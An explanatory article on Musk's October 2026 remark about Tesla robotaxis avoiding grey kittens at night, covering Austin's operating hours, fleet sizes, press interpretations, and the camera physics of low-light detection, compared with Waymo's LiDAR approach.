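# Musk's October 2026 remark about animals at night, and the debate over camera-only and LiDAR robotaxis

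## What did Musk say about animals at night, and which cars was he talking about?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, both sell robotaxi rides in American cities, but they disagree about which sensors the cars need. Waymo's cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. Critics have long argued that cameras will not work well enough in the dark. Musk has long opposed LiDAR, which he called "a fool's errand" in 2019. In October 2026 he wrote a short post about kittens, and both sides of the debate discussed it.

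### The post of 3 October 2026

Late on Friday 2 October, Tesla's Robotaxi account on X announced that the service in Austin, Texas, was "now available until 11pm", an hour later than before. Musk reposted the announcement in a post dated 3 October and explained why the cars did not run later. Lambert (2026) reproduced his post in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, an article for the electric-vehicle site Electrek. "The main thing we're trying to solve", Musk wrote, was how to keep the cars from hitting pets when they are "hard to see at night". He gave an example: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

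That is the whole post, apart from a line noting the new hour. Musk did not say how often the cars fail to see an animal or how many animals they had hit or narrowly avoided. He also did not compare the cars with human drivers or mention LiDAR. He wrote that pets are hard to see at night, which is true for people too, and that Tesla was working on the problem, but not that the cars fail to see pets. Popa (2026) used that stronger reading in the headline, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, and other writers did much the same. Musk's phrase "the main thing" also suggests that there were lesser things, but he named none.

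Within days, Musk defended the cameras, writing that they see very well in the dark when the AI is "doing the photon count", as quoted in Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Potter points out that this describes what the software might achieve and doesn't show how the Austin cars were performing that week.

Musk was writing about Tesla's Robotaxis in Austin. Some are Model Ys, which are ordinary family cars, and others are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying passengers in the city on 3 September 2026. He was not writing about the far larger number of Teslas whose owners pay for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driving software, and must watch the road while they use it. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article on Tesla's third-quarter results, puts active FSD subscriptions at 1.74 million.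 Popa notes that the owners' cars have the same cameras as the Robotaxis, so a weakness in the cameras themselves would affect cars well beyond Austin.

### What each car carries

A camera is a passive sensor that records light from sources such as the sun, street lamps or the car's headlights. It captures colour and fine detail, so software can use its images to read signs and traffic lights. But a single image doesn't record distances, so the software has to work them out, for instance from how things shift between frames or how large a familiar object appears.

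LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is an active sensor, meaning it sends out its own signal. It fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this many thousands of times a second in different directions, building up a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the car.

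Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. It also measures an object's speed directly, from the change in frequency that the object's motion causes in the echo, but its picture is much coarser than LiDAR's. Neither sensor needs street lighting, and Lambert says LiDAR works the same at midnight as at noon. With either sensor, the car will notice a kitten only if the kitten reflects enough of the signal.

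According to Popa, Tesla dropped radar from its cars in 2021 and, in 2022, ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with pulses of sound and mostly help with parking. It has never shipped LiDAR. Each Waymo car with the company's sixth-generation equipment has 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars. These cars therefore do everything with cameras that a Tesla does, and their LiDAR and radar give them two more independent ways to detect something lying in the road. Waymo's fleet runs around the clock, so these cars also drive at night.

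### Who is in the car

Tesla has used the name Robotaxi for quite different kinds of rides, and the history of its operating hours in Austin is confusing unless those kinds are kept separate.

The industry usually classifies driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering body SAE International maintains. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human watches the road the whole time and remains responsible. FSD (Supervised), which Tesla sells to owners, is a Level 2 system. At Level 4, the car needs no human to watch it as long as it stays within conditions its maker has set in advance, such as particular streets, weather and hours. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A 10 pm closing time is one of them, so people outside Tesla pay attention when the company moves it by an hour.

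A supervised ride has a Tesla employee in the car, and a driverless ride does not. In the San Francisco Bay Area that employee is a safety driver at the wheel, which EVMagz attributes to California's rules on commercial autonomous rides. In Austin the service started with a safety monitor in a front seat, and CBT News adds that staff also supported the rides remotely. By October 2026 the Austin rides were driverless, so no employee was in the car to brake if the software missed an animal.

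### How Austin's hours have moved

Tesla opened the Austin service on 22 June 2025 and took ride requests from 6 am to midnight. On 13 September 2025, it extended the closing time to 2 am (Teslarati, 2025), and it kept those hours until August 2026.

For most of that time, the cars that ran long hours had a safety monitor on board. Tesla gave its first driverless rides in Austin on 22 January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, as saying that the fleet included "a few" such vehicles. At first these cars ran only in daylight and typically stopped in mid-afternoon. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* dates the city's first driverless evening rides to 4 May 2026; Dallas and Houston had offered them since Tesla opened there in April.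 Tesla extended driverless rides to the whole Austin area on 3 June, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026). When Musk wrote about kittens, Tesla had been running driverless cars in Austin in the evenings for five months.

By 7 August 2026 Tesla had moved its robotaxi closing time from 2 am back to 10 pm, and it issued no statement explaining why. The date comes from Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories that relies on a single post on X. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes the same cut in *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026) and also found no official explanation. Schock's *Tesla rüstet Robotaxi-Flotte vor Cybercab-Start auf* (2026) instead presents the 6 am to 10 pm day as an extension across all of Tesla's cities. That may be true of some newer cities, but it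 cannot be right for Austin, where the service had closed at midnight or later since its first day.

It is unclear how many of the Austin rides between 10 pm and 2 am in June and July were driverless. Basenor states that the city's service had no safety drivers from 4 June, but also guesses that Tesla cut the hours to eliminate supervised rides late at night. If the guess is right for Austin, the driverless cars there may never have worked regularly past 10 pm before October. Otherwise, Tesla took away late hours that those cars had already been driving.

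On 4 September, Elluswamy told an X user who wanted to ride a Cybercab late at night that this would become possible in about a month, with the next piece of technology in the plan for version 15 of the driving software. He did not name the technology. IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026) notes that he also did not specify whether the change would reach the Cybercab first, the Model Y or both, and Tesla published no schedule by city. 华尔街见闻 reports that version 15 raises the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the neural network, from about one billion to about ten billion. Tesla's engineers split the work into seven parallel lines of improvement and merge each into the fleet's software when it is ready. Roughly 40 per cent had been merged by early September.

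A month later, riders in Austin got one more hour of service, and Musk posted about kittens at the same time. Lambert and Popa both noted that the service now closed earlier than on its first day. That was correct on 3 October, but the midnight close of June 2025 applied to cars with a human monitor in the front seat, so the two closing times are not directly comparable.

The comparison also went out of date quickly. On 17 October Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin*, reported on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio that closing time had moved to midnight. Five days later a rider named David Moss posted a screenshot of the app with a 1 am close. According to Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*, a yellow banner in the screenshot announced a last call at 1 am, with rides limited to nearby destinations, so service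 in the final hour was only partial. The evidence for these two extensions is thinner than for the 11 pm close, which Tesla's account announced. Rockweew reports no explanation from Tesla of what had changed in the nineteen days since the kitten post, and no claim that the cars had become better at seeing animals.

According to Rockweew, Elluswamy promised on Tesla's 21 October earnings call that service would run until 2 am "very soon" and around the clock by the end of 2026. So his early September target had slipped by about two months. As of early December, the 1 am close still appears to be in force, and there is no report yet of a 2 am close or all-night service. Tesla has meanwhile kept adding cities. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that rides began there on 9 November.

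### How many cars there are

Waymo had about 2,500 active cars in ten cities in April 2026, according to Electrek (2026), and about 4,000 by October. For Tesla, however, writers have published figures ranging from 17 to 420 within about ten weeks, and much of the variation is because they counted different things.

| Figure | Date (2026) | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 | August | Austin fleet running without safety monitors, from The Next Web's own tracking | Popa |
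| About 85 | Early September | Cars active in paid service across the United States, a community estimate | 华尔街见闻 |
| About 200 | Early September | Cars qualified for driverless use, from tracking data that CNBC cited | 华尔街见闻 |
| 420 | Early September | Robotaxis on the Texas motor-vehicle register: 375 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs | 华尔街见闻 |
| 300 | 17 October | The fleet in the report on Austin's midnight close, with no clear split between Cybercabs and Model Ys | Rockweew |

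A car can be on the state register for months without carrying anyone, and a car that qualifies for driverless use may be charging, under repair or waiting for service to open in a city. The low figures miss some cars, because volunteers and journalists who track a fleet from outside count only the ones they see. Texas had only 45 Cybercabs on its register six weeks before the October figure of 300, so that figure more likely covers both models.

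Tesla's reported mileage provides a check on these fleet counts. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) draws on Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that compiles the companies' own safety reports. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla reported 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard, 30 per cent more than the week before. Seventeen cars could not have driven that far, since each would have needed to cover about 3,700 miles a day. With 85 cars, each would have driven about 740 miles a day, which means averaging 43 miles an hour for seventeen hours without stopping to charge or pick anyone up. With 300 cars, each would have driven about 210 miles a day, which is plausible for a taxi. Either the fleet grew very fast between August and mid-October, or the August counts missed a good part of it. In both cases, the figure of 17, which was still in circulation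 when Musk wrote his post, is a poor guide to how many cars he was talking about.

Tesla's service was small outside Austin. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars in Houston in late October. In its best week, the service drove 558,000 driverless miles across all cities, presumably most of them in Austin.

Musk took the Austin figure as proof that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends, so he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's April-to-June average in the city, about 406,000 miles a week. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week over those months, about seven times Tesla's best.

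The gap in driving experience is even wider. Tesla's driverless cars had covered about two million miles (nearly 3.2 million kilometres) by the end of September, while Waymo's had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June. Waymo's cars also drive between 2 am and 6 am, when Tesla has not yet offered rides in Austin.

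## How did commentators read the remark, and does it explain the short hours?

Lambert's article appeared on the morning of 3 October, and much of the later coverage either cites it or follows its reasoning. He read Musk's post as an explanation of Tesla's short night hours and argued that LiDAR would remove the problem. By 8 October, writers had covered the post in at least six languages. Some stayed close to Musk's wording, but more said he had conceded that his cars see badly in the dark.

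### From "trying to solve" to "can't be trusted"

Musk wrote that pets are "hard to see at night" but did not specify who or what has trouble seeing them. Lambert specified the cars, writing in his opening sentence that they "have a hard time seeing pets in the dark". In the headline at the top of his article, Musk "explains" the night hours, but in the version for browser tabs and search results he "admits" that the Robotaxi "struggles to see pets at night". "Admits" implies a fault, so it presents a progress report as a concession. Several later writers used "admits" or its equivalent in their own language.

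Popa went further the next day. He wrote in his summary that the robotaxis are "still working on spotting animals that blend into the road", which is close to the post, but in the article's first sentence he wrote that they "still cannot reliably see pets". It is reasonable to infer something like this, because a company does not call something its main problem if it has already solved it. The cars presumably miss some animals, or brake for too many things that are not animals. But Musk gave no rate. Readers of Popa's headline will probably picture a car that misses animals often, perhaps one kitten in three, though a car that misses one in ten thousand is also not perfectly reliable.

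*Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026), published on the technology site Futurism on 5 October, widened the claim in Musk's post from animals to night driving as a whole. Tangermann's text is milder than his headline. He writes that LiDAR and radar could give Tesla's cars "a major leg up", which could also be true of a car that people have good reason to trust. A day later, Potter wrote on the car site Motor1 that "the holdup isn't weather or traffic" but pets. Musk had neither mentioned weather or traffic nor ruled them out.

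Two French articles read the remark very differently. Linternaute's *Elon Musk dit que Tesla travaille à empêcher les robotaxis de renverser* (2026) reports that Tesla is working to stop its robotaxis from hitting grey cats, while Loupia's *Elon Musk reconnaît que les Robotaxis Tesla voient mal certains animaux la nuit* (2026) has Musk acknowledging that the cars see certain animals poorly. The headline of a third article, Developpez.com's *Elon Musk reconnaît que les robotaxis de Tesla ont un « problème avec les chats »* (2026), also contrasts Tesla's cameras with Waymo, which supposedly has no such trouble "grâce au LiDAR" (thanks to LiDAR). The headline puts "problem with cats" in quotation marks, but Musk's post does not contain that phrase or mention Waymo or LiDAR.

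Other outlets changed the story in different ways. In the Israeli business daily Globes, ריזמן (2026) presented cats as an unexpected obstacle to later hours in *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק*. Lenta.ru's *Илон Маск назвал главную сложность для беспилотных машин по ночам* (2026) presented the difficulty Musk described for Tesla's cars as the main one for driverless cars in general. In Hungary, PCWPlus.hu's *Elon Musk szerint a robotaxija már mindent tud* reported that camera limits made night operation impossible for now. That was wrong when it appeared on 6 October, because the Austin cars were driving for nearly four hours after sunset.

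The Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) carried a careful report of Musk's remark and, four days later, one that misquoted him. The first, *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), came from the technology site IT之家 on 4 October and presented Tesla as working hard on recognising pets at night. The second, *马斯克也无奈！特斯拉无人驾驶出租车竟被灰色小猫给难住了* (2026), came from another technology site, 快科技, and called small animals the "biggest obstacle" to all-night service. It also attributed a longer quotation to Musk, ending with the claim that a pure-vision system finds it hard to tell the kitten from the road. That claim is the critics' argument and does not appear in Musk's post.

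These articles mostly repeat one short post by Musk and one interpretation of it. Popa credits Electrek for Musk's words, and Tangermann credits it for the observation about sunset discussed below. Potter links to the post itself, but his explanation opens with the same phrase as Lambert's and Popa's, "cameras need light and contrast". The 快科技 piece cites unnamed overseas media and repeats several of Potter's points in the same order.

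IT之家 added that Tesla's manual for the Cybercab warns that poor light, including on roads at night with few or no street lamps, limits the cameras' ability to supply accurate images. As evidence that Tesla knows its cameras do worse in the dark, the manual is better than the post, because Tesla wrote it deliberately and it mentions the cameras explicitly. But a manual is also a legal document, and carmakers warn of many weaknesses without measuring how much they matter.

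### The argument the critics share

Lambert, Popa, Potter and Tangermann differ in tone, but put together, their articles support an argument with five steps:

1. A camera needs light, and it needs contrast between an object and whatever lies behind it.
2. A grey animal on a grey road at night offers little of either.
3. LiDAR and radar need neither.
4. Tesla's lack of LiDAR therefore explains why its robotaxis stop early.
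5. Camera-only driving is therefore a mistake.

The statements about the physics of cameras and LiDAR are roughly right, but they need qualifying. A car has headlights, so the road ahead is never completely dark, and dark fur reflects less of a laser pulse than pale fur does. Tangermann's assurance that the sensors could "certainly" pick up kittens of any shade is therefore too strong.

The claim about hours is different because it concerns a decision Tesla made. It is true only if pets are the reason for the short hours and Teslas with LiDAR would run later than Teslas without it. Musk's post gives some support to the idea that pets are the reason. He put the sentence about pets next to the new closing time, and the natural reading is that pets explain the closing time, although he never said so explicitly. The post gives no evidence about what LiDAR would change.

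Critics who make that second point usually cite Waymo, whose cars carry LiDAR and run all night. But Waymo's cars also have radar, and when Musk wrote his post they had covered more than a hundred times as many driverless miles as Tesla's. Either difference could explain a good part of the gap in hours.

Critics were calling camera-only driving a mistake long before the kitten post. *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach In Keynote Address* (Prior, 2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, attacked Tesla's approach in an August speech. Potter quotes Dolgov as saying that the safety of a camera system "flattens out way too early", so that more miles and more training data stop making it safer. The Texas Tribune (2026) contrasted Tesla's cameras with the LiDAR and radar of Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, when it covered the Cybercab's launch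 in Austin in early September. The kitten post gave critics of camera-only driving a vivid example but no measurement, and confirming or refuting Dolgov's claim about a plateau would require measurements over several years.

### Does darkness explain a closing time of 10 or 11 pm?

Lambert also noticed a problem with Musk's explanation. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 pm. Twilight is over by 8:30, and the sky gets no darker from then until morning, apart from changes in moonlight. So a car that can cope with a grey kitten at 9:30 can also cope with it on the same street at 10:30. Tangermann repeats the point, crediting Electrek, and concludes that Musk's honesty about his reasons is "murky".

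The timetable also suggests that Tesla was not setting its hours to limit driving in the dark. The service opens at 6 am, and in early October the sun does not rise over Austin until about 7:25, so the cars were driving in the dark every morning. Evening driving in the dark had increased as the days got shorter. When Tesla moved the closing time to 10 pm in early August, the sun was setting at about 8:20, leaving an hour and forty minutes of driving after sunset. By the beginning of October, the same closing time left two and three-quarter hours. If Tesla had been limiting its cars to the amount of darkness it thought they could manage, it would have had to close earlier during September, but it kept the 10 pm closing time.

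This is a problem for the critics as well as for Musk. If pets do not explain the short hours, the hours are not evidence that the cameras fail to see pets. A critic can still hold that Musk conceded a weakness and that something else keeps the hours short, but must then give up the fourth step of the argument, and with it the claim that Tesla runs fewer hours because it lacks LiDAR.

There is a version of Musk's explanation that survives the sunset objection. The number of animals the fleet can expect to hit in a night is roughly

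expected hits = miles driven in the dark × animals met per mile × chance of hitting each one.

Darkness affects the last term, which hardly changes between 10 and 11 pm, but the mileage does change. In early October, a service running from 6 am to 10 pm drives in the dark for a little over four hours. Closing at 11 pm adds about a quarter to that time, and closing at 1 am adds nearly three quarters. With the same number of cars on the road, the expected number of hits rises in proportion. So a company that knew its cars had some trouble with small animals might sensibly add night hours one at a time. Musk's post is compatible with that policy, since he didn't claim that 11 pm was darker than 10 pm.

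But if Tesla was limiting its exposure to animals, its approach was odd, because the number of miles matters as much as the hour. Lambert's figures for Austin show driverless mileage rising by 30 per cent in the week that ended on 18 October. The midnight close began at about the end of that week, so it can explain only a little of the rise. Unless nearly all the new miles were in daylight, Tesla was adding night driving at least as fast by expanding its fleet as by extending its hours.

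The earlier operating hours also count against the strong claim that cameras cannot work late at night. Teslas with cameras and no LiDAR carried passengers in Austin until 2 am for almost eleven months before August 2026. Most of those cars had a safety monitor in the front seat who might have seen a cat that the software missed, so this is evidence that the cars could operate at 1 am with a monitor, but not that they could do so without one.

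Within three weeks of the post, Tesla moved the closing time to midnight and then to 1 am, with no report that it had fitted a new sensor. Potter had written on 6 October that the extra hour appeared to be the limit of what the company was willing to risk, but Tesla extended the hours again eleven days later. Whatever kept the cars off the road at 11:30 pm in early October, Tesla could remove it without LiDAR. Either the software improved, or Tesla accepted a risk it had previously declined, or the obstacle had little to do with seeing animals. An outsider cannot tell which from the closing times alone.

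### Other explanations for the hours

The best-supported explanation is a software release. The 11 pm close arrived four weeks after Elluswamy publicly tied late-night Cybercab rides to version 15 of the driving software. Because he made the link beforehand, it is more convincing than an explanation offered afterwards. However, the change added only one hour, when people had hoped for the whole night. DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi运营延至午夜* (2026) also gives version 15 as the main reason for the midnight close, and adds that Tesla means it to help with recognition at night. That brief is labelled as AI-generated and describes the version as still about to be released, so it adds very little evidence.

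Musk's explanation about kittens and Elluswamy's about software are compatible, because recognising low-contrast animals may be one of the things the new software had to do before Tesla would run later.

The pattern of changes to Tesla's hours suggests a staged release more than a response to conditions on particular streets. In early September, according to now財經's *自駕的士丨特斯拉Robotaxi下月或實現全天候運營*, the paid service ran from 6 am to 10 pm in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami and Orlando. These cities differ in street lighting, traffic and presumably the number of stray animals, so a company that had studied each one would be unlikely to choose the same closing time for all five. In October Tesla changed the hours in Austin first, as a company with one kind of car and new software would do if it wanted to try the change in one place before the others.

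Later at night, shops switch off their signs and fewer other cars help light the road with their headlights. The emptier streets also let a car travel faster, which leaves it less time to brake. These changes could make driving harder at 11:30 pm than at 9:30 pm, even though the sky is equally dark, and they are the best answer to the sunset objection. But Musk mentioned none of them, and the commentators offered no measurements from Austin. Lighter traffic also reduces the risk in one way, because there are fewer cars to collide with.

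Animal activity is a weaker explanation for the short hours than it looks, because cats tend to be most active around dusk and dawn, and the Austin timetable already included both in early October. Cats may sit in the road more readily once traffic has died down, but showing this would require a count of animals by hour.

Staffing is a plausible explanation for the short hours, but there is almost no documentation to support it. A driverless service still needs people to assist cars remotely and others to retrieve cars that get stuck. A night shift costs about the same whether the fleet provides fifty rides or five hundred, so the cost per ride is high for a small service and falls as it grows. The Austin fleet appears to have grown in October, when the hours did too. Basenor's guess that Tesla cut the hours in August to stop offering supervised rides late at night is also a staffing explanation.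 The 1 am close came with a last call and a restriction to nearby destinations, which would suit a shift that ends at a fixed time, but also any service that needs its cars back by closing time.

Low demand does not explain a 10 pm close. Bars in Texas can serve until 2 am, and the hours before then are good for taxis. Teslarati, a generally Tesla-friendly site, made a similar point about an earlier extension into the evening, saying that people want rides for dinner and entertainment and that a car earns more when it works longer. Demand may still have influenced when Tesla extended the hours. The 1 am close came in the same week as the Formula 1 race in Austin, and Rockweew reports that Tesla added the circuit to its service area in time for the race. The race gave Tesla a reason to want later hours that week, but it doesn't explain why the cars had been unable or not allowed to run that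 late before.

Charging does not explain the short hours. If the fleet has 300 cars, each drives about 210 miles a day, and an electric car can recharge between rides at that mileage. An operator can also charge some cars while others work, so the whole fleet does not need to stop at once for five or more hours.

### How Musk and others defend the remark

Musk made the fullest defence himself, in a livestreamed interview with Tesla Owners of Silicon Valley. He claimed that Waymo's cars were "pet destroyers" and said "we don't want to run over the pets". Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash over safety*, reported the claim for Fox Business on 12 October, along with an upcoming Tesla update for detecting animals in difficult conditions at night. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis 'pet destroyers' and claims Tesla has the answer* (Ghanamma, 2026),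 a Ghanaian news site's repost of a longer Daily Mail account, adds that Musk said Tesla had solved the problem. He gave no date for the update and no data on how well it worked.

In the interview, he also described the hard case more exactly than in his post, as grey kittens on grey tarmac "with tar seams at night in low visibility". Tar seams are the dark lines left when road crews seal cracks, and in a camera image a short piece of one can look much like a small dark animal. If the car brakes for every such patch, the ride will be jerky and the car behind may hit it. If it ignores them all, it will eventually ignore a kitten. The difficulty Musk described is therefore partly in telling an animal from road markings and repairs, since the camera may capture the kitten clearly while the software classifies it as tar.

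The remark can be read in Tesla's favour, as a sign of caution. If Tesla thinks its cars might hit small animals late at night, keeping the cars off the road then is what a regulator would want. Tesla also has commercial reasons to be careful. In a Pew survey from February, which The Texas Tribune cites, seven in ten American adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car. A Waymo had also killed a well-known San Francisco cat a year before the remark, causing great public anger, so Musk knew that one pet's death could damage a robotaxi company's reputation. On this view, critics of the short hours are unfair, because they would surely have criticised Tesla for running late too.

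This caution would be more persuasive if it had covered the whole night. The cars were still running at 9 pm, when a kitten on an unlit street was in as much danger as at 11:30. Defenders can reply that a company finds out what its cars can do by running a limited service in the dark. Teslarati had read the earlier evening extension this way, as a low-light test that would also provide training data and prepare for service close to 24 hours a day. That fairly describes how engineers widen the conditions in which a system may operate, but it also means that Tesla was testing cars on public roads, without a person in them, while Musk was naming a type of animal they were still learning to avoid.

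Human drivers miss such animals too, and Musk's wording suggests comparing Tesla's cars with them. Nobody expects taxi drivers to stop working at night because they sometimes hit cats. If a Tesla hits fewer animals per mile than a human driver would on the same streets at the same hour, then running it late spares some animals, whatever sensors it uses. The critics compare Tesla with Waymo instead, which is also fair for a city or a passenger choosing between the two. Musk supplied no figures for either comparison. The comparison with human drivers is also a weak defence of this post because it supports running all night. If Tesla believed that its cars already avoided animals in the dark better than human drivers do, and that this was good enough, pets would not have been a reason to stop at 11.

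The most important defence for the larger dispute is that software will close the gap without new sensors. Musk made this argument on the day of the post, when he answered a comment with his line about AI that does "the photon count". Potter added a caveat about that line, and the 快科技 article of 8 October went further, stating that the ability was only a theoretical limit and was not yet running in any car. Neither writer cites a test, and neither did Musk.

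The events of October support Musk more than most of the commentary did. He named a problem on the 3rd, claimed soon afterwards to have solved it, and by the 22nd the cars were running two hours later into the night with the sensors they already had. Anyone relying on the PCWPlus.hu or Motor1 articles would not have expected that. What has happened since supports him less. If perception of small animals was the last obstacle and Tesla had removed it, the remaining hours should have followed quickly, and Elluswamy did promise a 2 am close "very soon". Six weeks later, the service in Austin still appeared to stop at 1 am.

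## Why is a grey kitten on dark asphalt hard for a camera to see?

Lambert calls low light and low contrast "the textbook weakness of cameras". Whether a camera can pick out an animal depends on the light, the animal's contrast with the road and its size in the image. A short calculation shows how much of each a camera needs and helps check Musk's reply that cameras see well in the dark when the AI counts photons.

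### From the headlights to the brakes

On a city street at night, the light comes from headlights and street lamps. At twice the distance, a headlight beam covers four times the area, so everything in it gets a quarter of the light. Carmakers also aim low beams slightly downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers. This matters less for a kitten than for a pedestrian, because a kitten is short enough to stay inside the beam at distances where a person's head and chest are above it.

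Worn asphalt reflects roughly a tenth of the light that reaches it, and a grey kitten's coat may reflect about the same. The contrast between them also depends on the direction of the light. Street lamps shine down on the road and leave the kitten's side in shade, so it tends to look darker than the road. Headlights shine along the road and hit the kitten's side almost squarely, so it tends to look paler. Where both kinds of light mix, the two effects can cancel. As a car approaches, a kitten that first appears dark may fade into the road before it reappears as a pale shape. A grey kitten is therefore very hard to see at some distances and under some lamps, but much easier to see elsewhere.

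The camera's lens collects a little of the reflected light through an opening a few millimetres wide. Dirt on the glass and glare from oncoming headlights spread stray light across the image, which brightens the kitten and the road equally and so reduces the contrast between them. Behind the lens, a colour filter over each pixel of the sensor lets through mainly red, green or blue light and absorbs the rest, which is more than half of the light that reaches it.

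Each pixel converts photons, the particles of light, into electrons and stores them until the exposure ends. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 20 electrons on average may collect 15 in one frame and 24 in the next, even when nothing in the scene changes. Engineers call this variation shot noise. The circuit that measures the stored charge adds a smaller error, called read noise.

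A longer exposure collects more light but blurs whatever moves across the image. In a sixtieth of a second, a kitten running across the road at 3 metres per second covers 5 centimetres, perhaps a quarter of its length. A kitten sitting straight ahead hardly blurs, because it stays at nearly the same point in the image as the car approaches. When the car turns at a junction, the whole image blurs.

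In most cameras, an image signal processor then turns the readings into a picture for people to look at. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical steps: removing noise, filling in the colours that each pixel's filter blocked, correcting the colour balance, brightening the dark tones (gamma correction) and compressing the result. The paper warns that noise removal can also erase fine structures, particularly in dark areas. The faint texture of grey fur looks much like noise, so the processor may smooth it away too.

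The neural network has to recognise the animal in what remains. Many networks shrink the image first to save time, which blurs a small outline. Few training clips are likely to show a grey kitten on an unlit street. The network must also tell the kitten from the tar seams that Musk mentioned in his October interview. The driving software then has to decide whether to brake for a patch that is only probably an animal, balancing false alarms against misses.

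### How much contrast is enough?

Contrast, C, is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the background's brightness. If the road reflects 10 per cent of the light and the fur 11 per cent, and both receive the same light, C is 0.1.

Suppose that each pixel showing the road collects N electrons on average, that the kitten covers n pixels, and that the read noise is r electrons. The kitten changes the count by C·N in each pixel, or C·N·n over its whole area. Shot noise has a variance equal to the average count, N, and read noise adds r². Over n pixels the variance is n·(N + r²), and the typical random error is the square root of that. Dividing the kitten's signal by the error gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

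SNR = C·N·n / √(n·(N + r²))

The physicist Albert Rose, who worked on early television cameras, proposed that a viewer needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 to pick out an object reliably. This rule of thumb, called the Rose criterion, makes sense for a car too, because noise could look like a kitten in many parts of an image. A two-million-pixel image contains 20,000 separate patches of 100 pixels. If the software flagged every patch at least 4 standard deviations brighter than the road, noise alone would trigger it about 19 times a second at 30 frames a second. At 5 standard deviations, noise would trigger it about once every six seconds, and the software could dismiss most of those false alarms by checking the next frame.

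This example uses C = 0.1, N = 20, n = 100 and r = 2, which are illustrative values and do not come from Tesla's cameras. A small pixel might collect about 20 electrons in a sixtieth of a second on a dimly lit residential street. A kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 high covers about 100 pixels at 40 metres if the camera has 40 pixels per degree of view. In any single pixel, the kitten adds 2 electrons while the random error is nearly 5, so one pixel is not enough to detect it. Over all 100 pixels, the kitten adds 200 electrons and the error is 49. The ratio is 4.1, just below the Rose criterion.

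| Change to the example | SNR |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| No read noise (r = 0) | 4.5 |
| Stray light equal to the light from the road (C = 0.05, N = 40) | 3.0 |
| Twice the contrast (C = 0.2) | 8.2 |
| Four times the light (N = 80) | 8.7 |
| Half the distance, lit only by headlights (N = 80, n = 400) | 17.5 |

Doubling the contrast doubles the ratio, while doubling the light raises it by only about half. Stray light can even make the kitten harder to see, because it carries no information about the kitten. Distance has the largest effect, since a nearer kitten covers more pixels and receives more light from the headlights.

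### Is there time to stop?

A car's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and firm braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, a car at 30 mph needs about 20 metres to stop, 7 before the brakes act and 13 while they do. At 45 mph it needs about 39 metres.

Low beams typically light about 50 to 75 metres of road, which is further than a car needs to stop on city streets. But a camera may not be able to pick out a kitten as soon as the light reaches it. If only headlights light the kitten in the example, and its contrast stays the same, the ratio reaches 5 when the car is about 36 metres away. At 30 mph the car can stop well short of the kitten. At 45 mph it needs nearly 3 metres more to stop, and it is still doing about 13 mph when it reaches the kitten.

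Slowing down would solve this case, because at 40 mph the car stops in 32 metres. Any car, whatever its sensors, can reduce the risk by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect small objects. That doesn't help when a cat runs out from between two parked cars, because the camera couldn't see it before then.

### Does counting photons solve the problem?

In his October reply, Musk used "photon count" loosely, since an ordinary camera sensor measures accumulated charge, not individual photons. He meant that the neural network gets the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image.

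Musk had explained the idea eighteen months earlier, on Tesla's April 2025 earnings call (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The analyst Colin Langan asked how a camera-only car would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare doesn't blind the camera, because Tesla uses "direct photon counting" and bypasses the image signal processor. He said the processor washes out the picture and "actually adds noise". He called this a breakthrough that Tesla had made "some time ago" and said the car could also see in "what appears to be the blackest of night".

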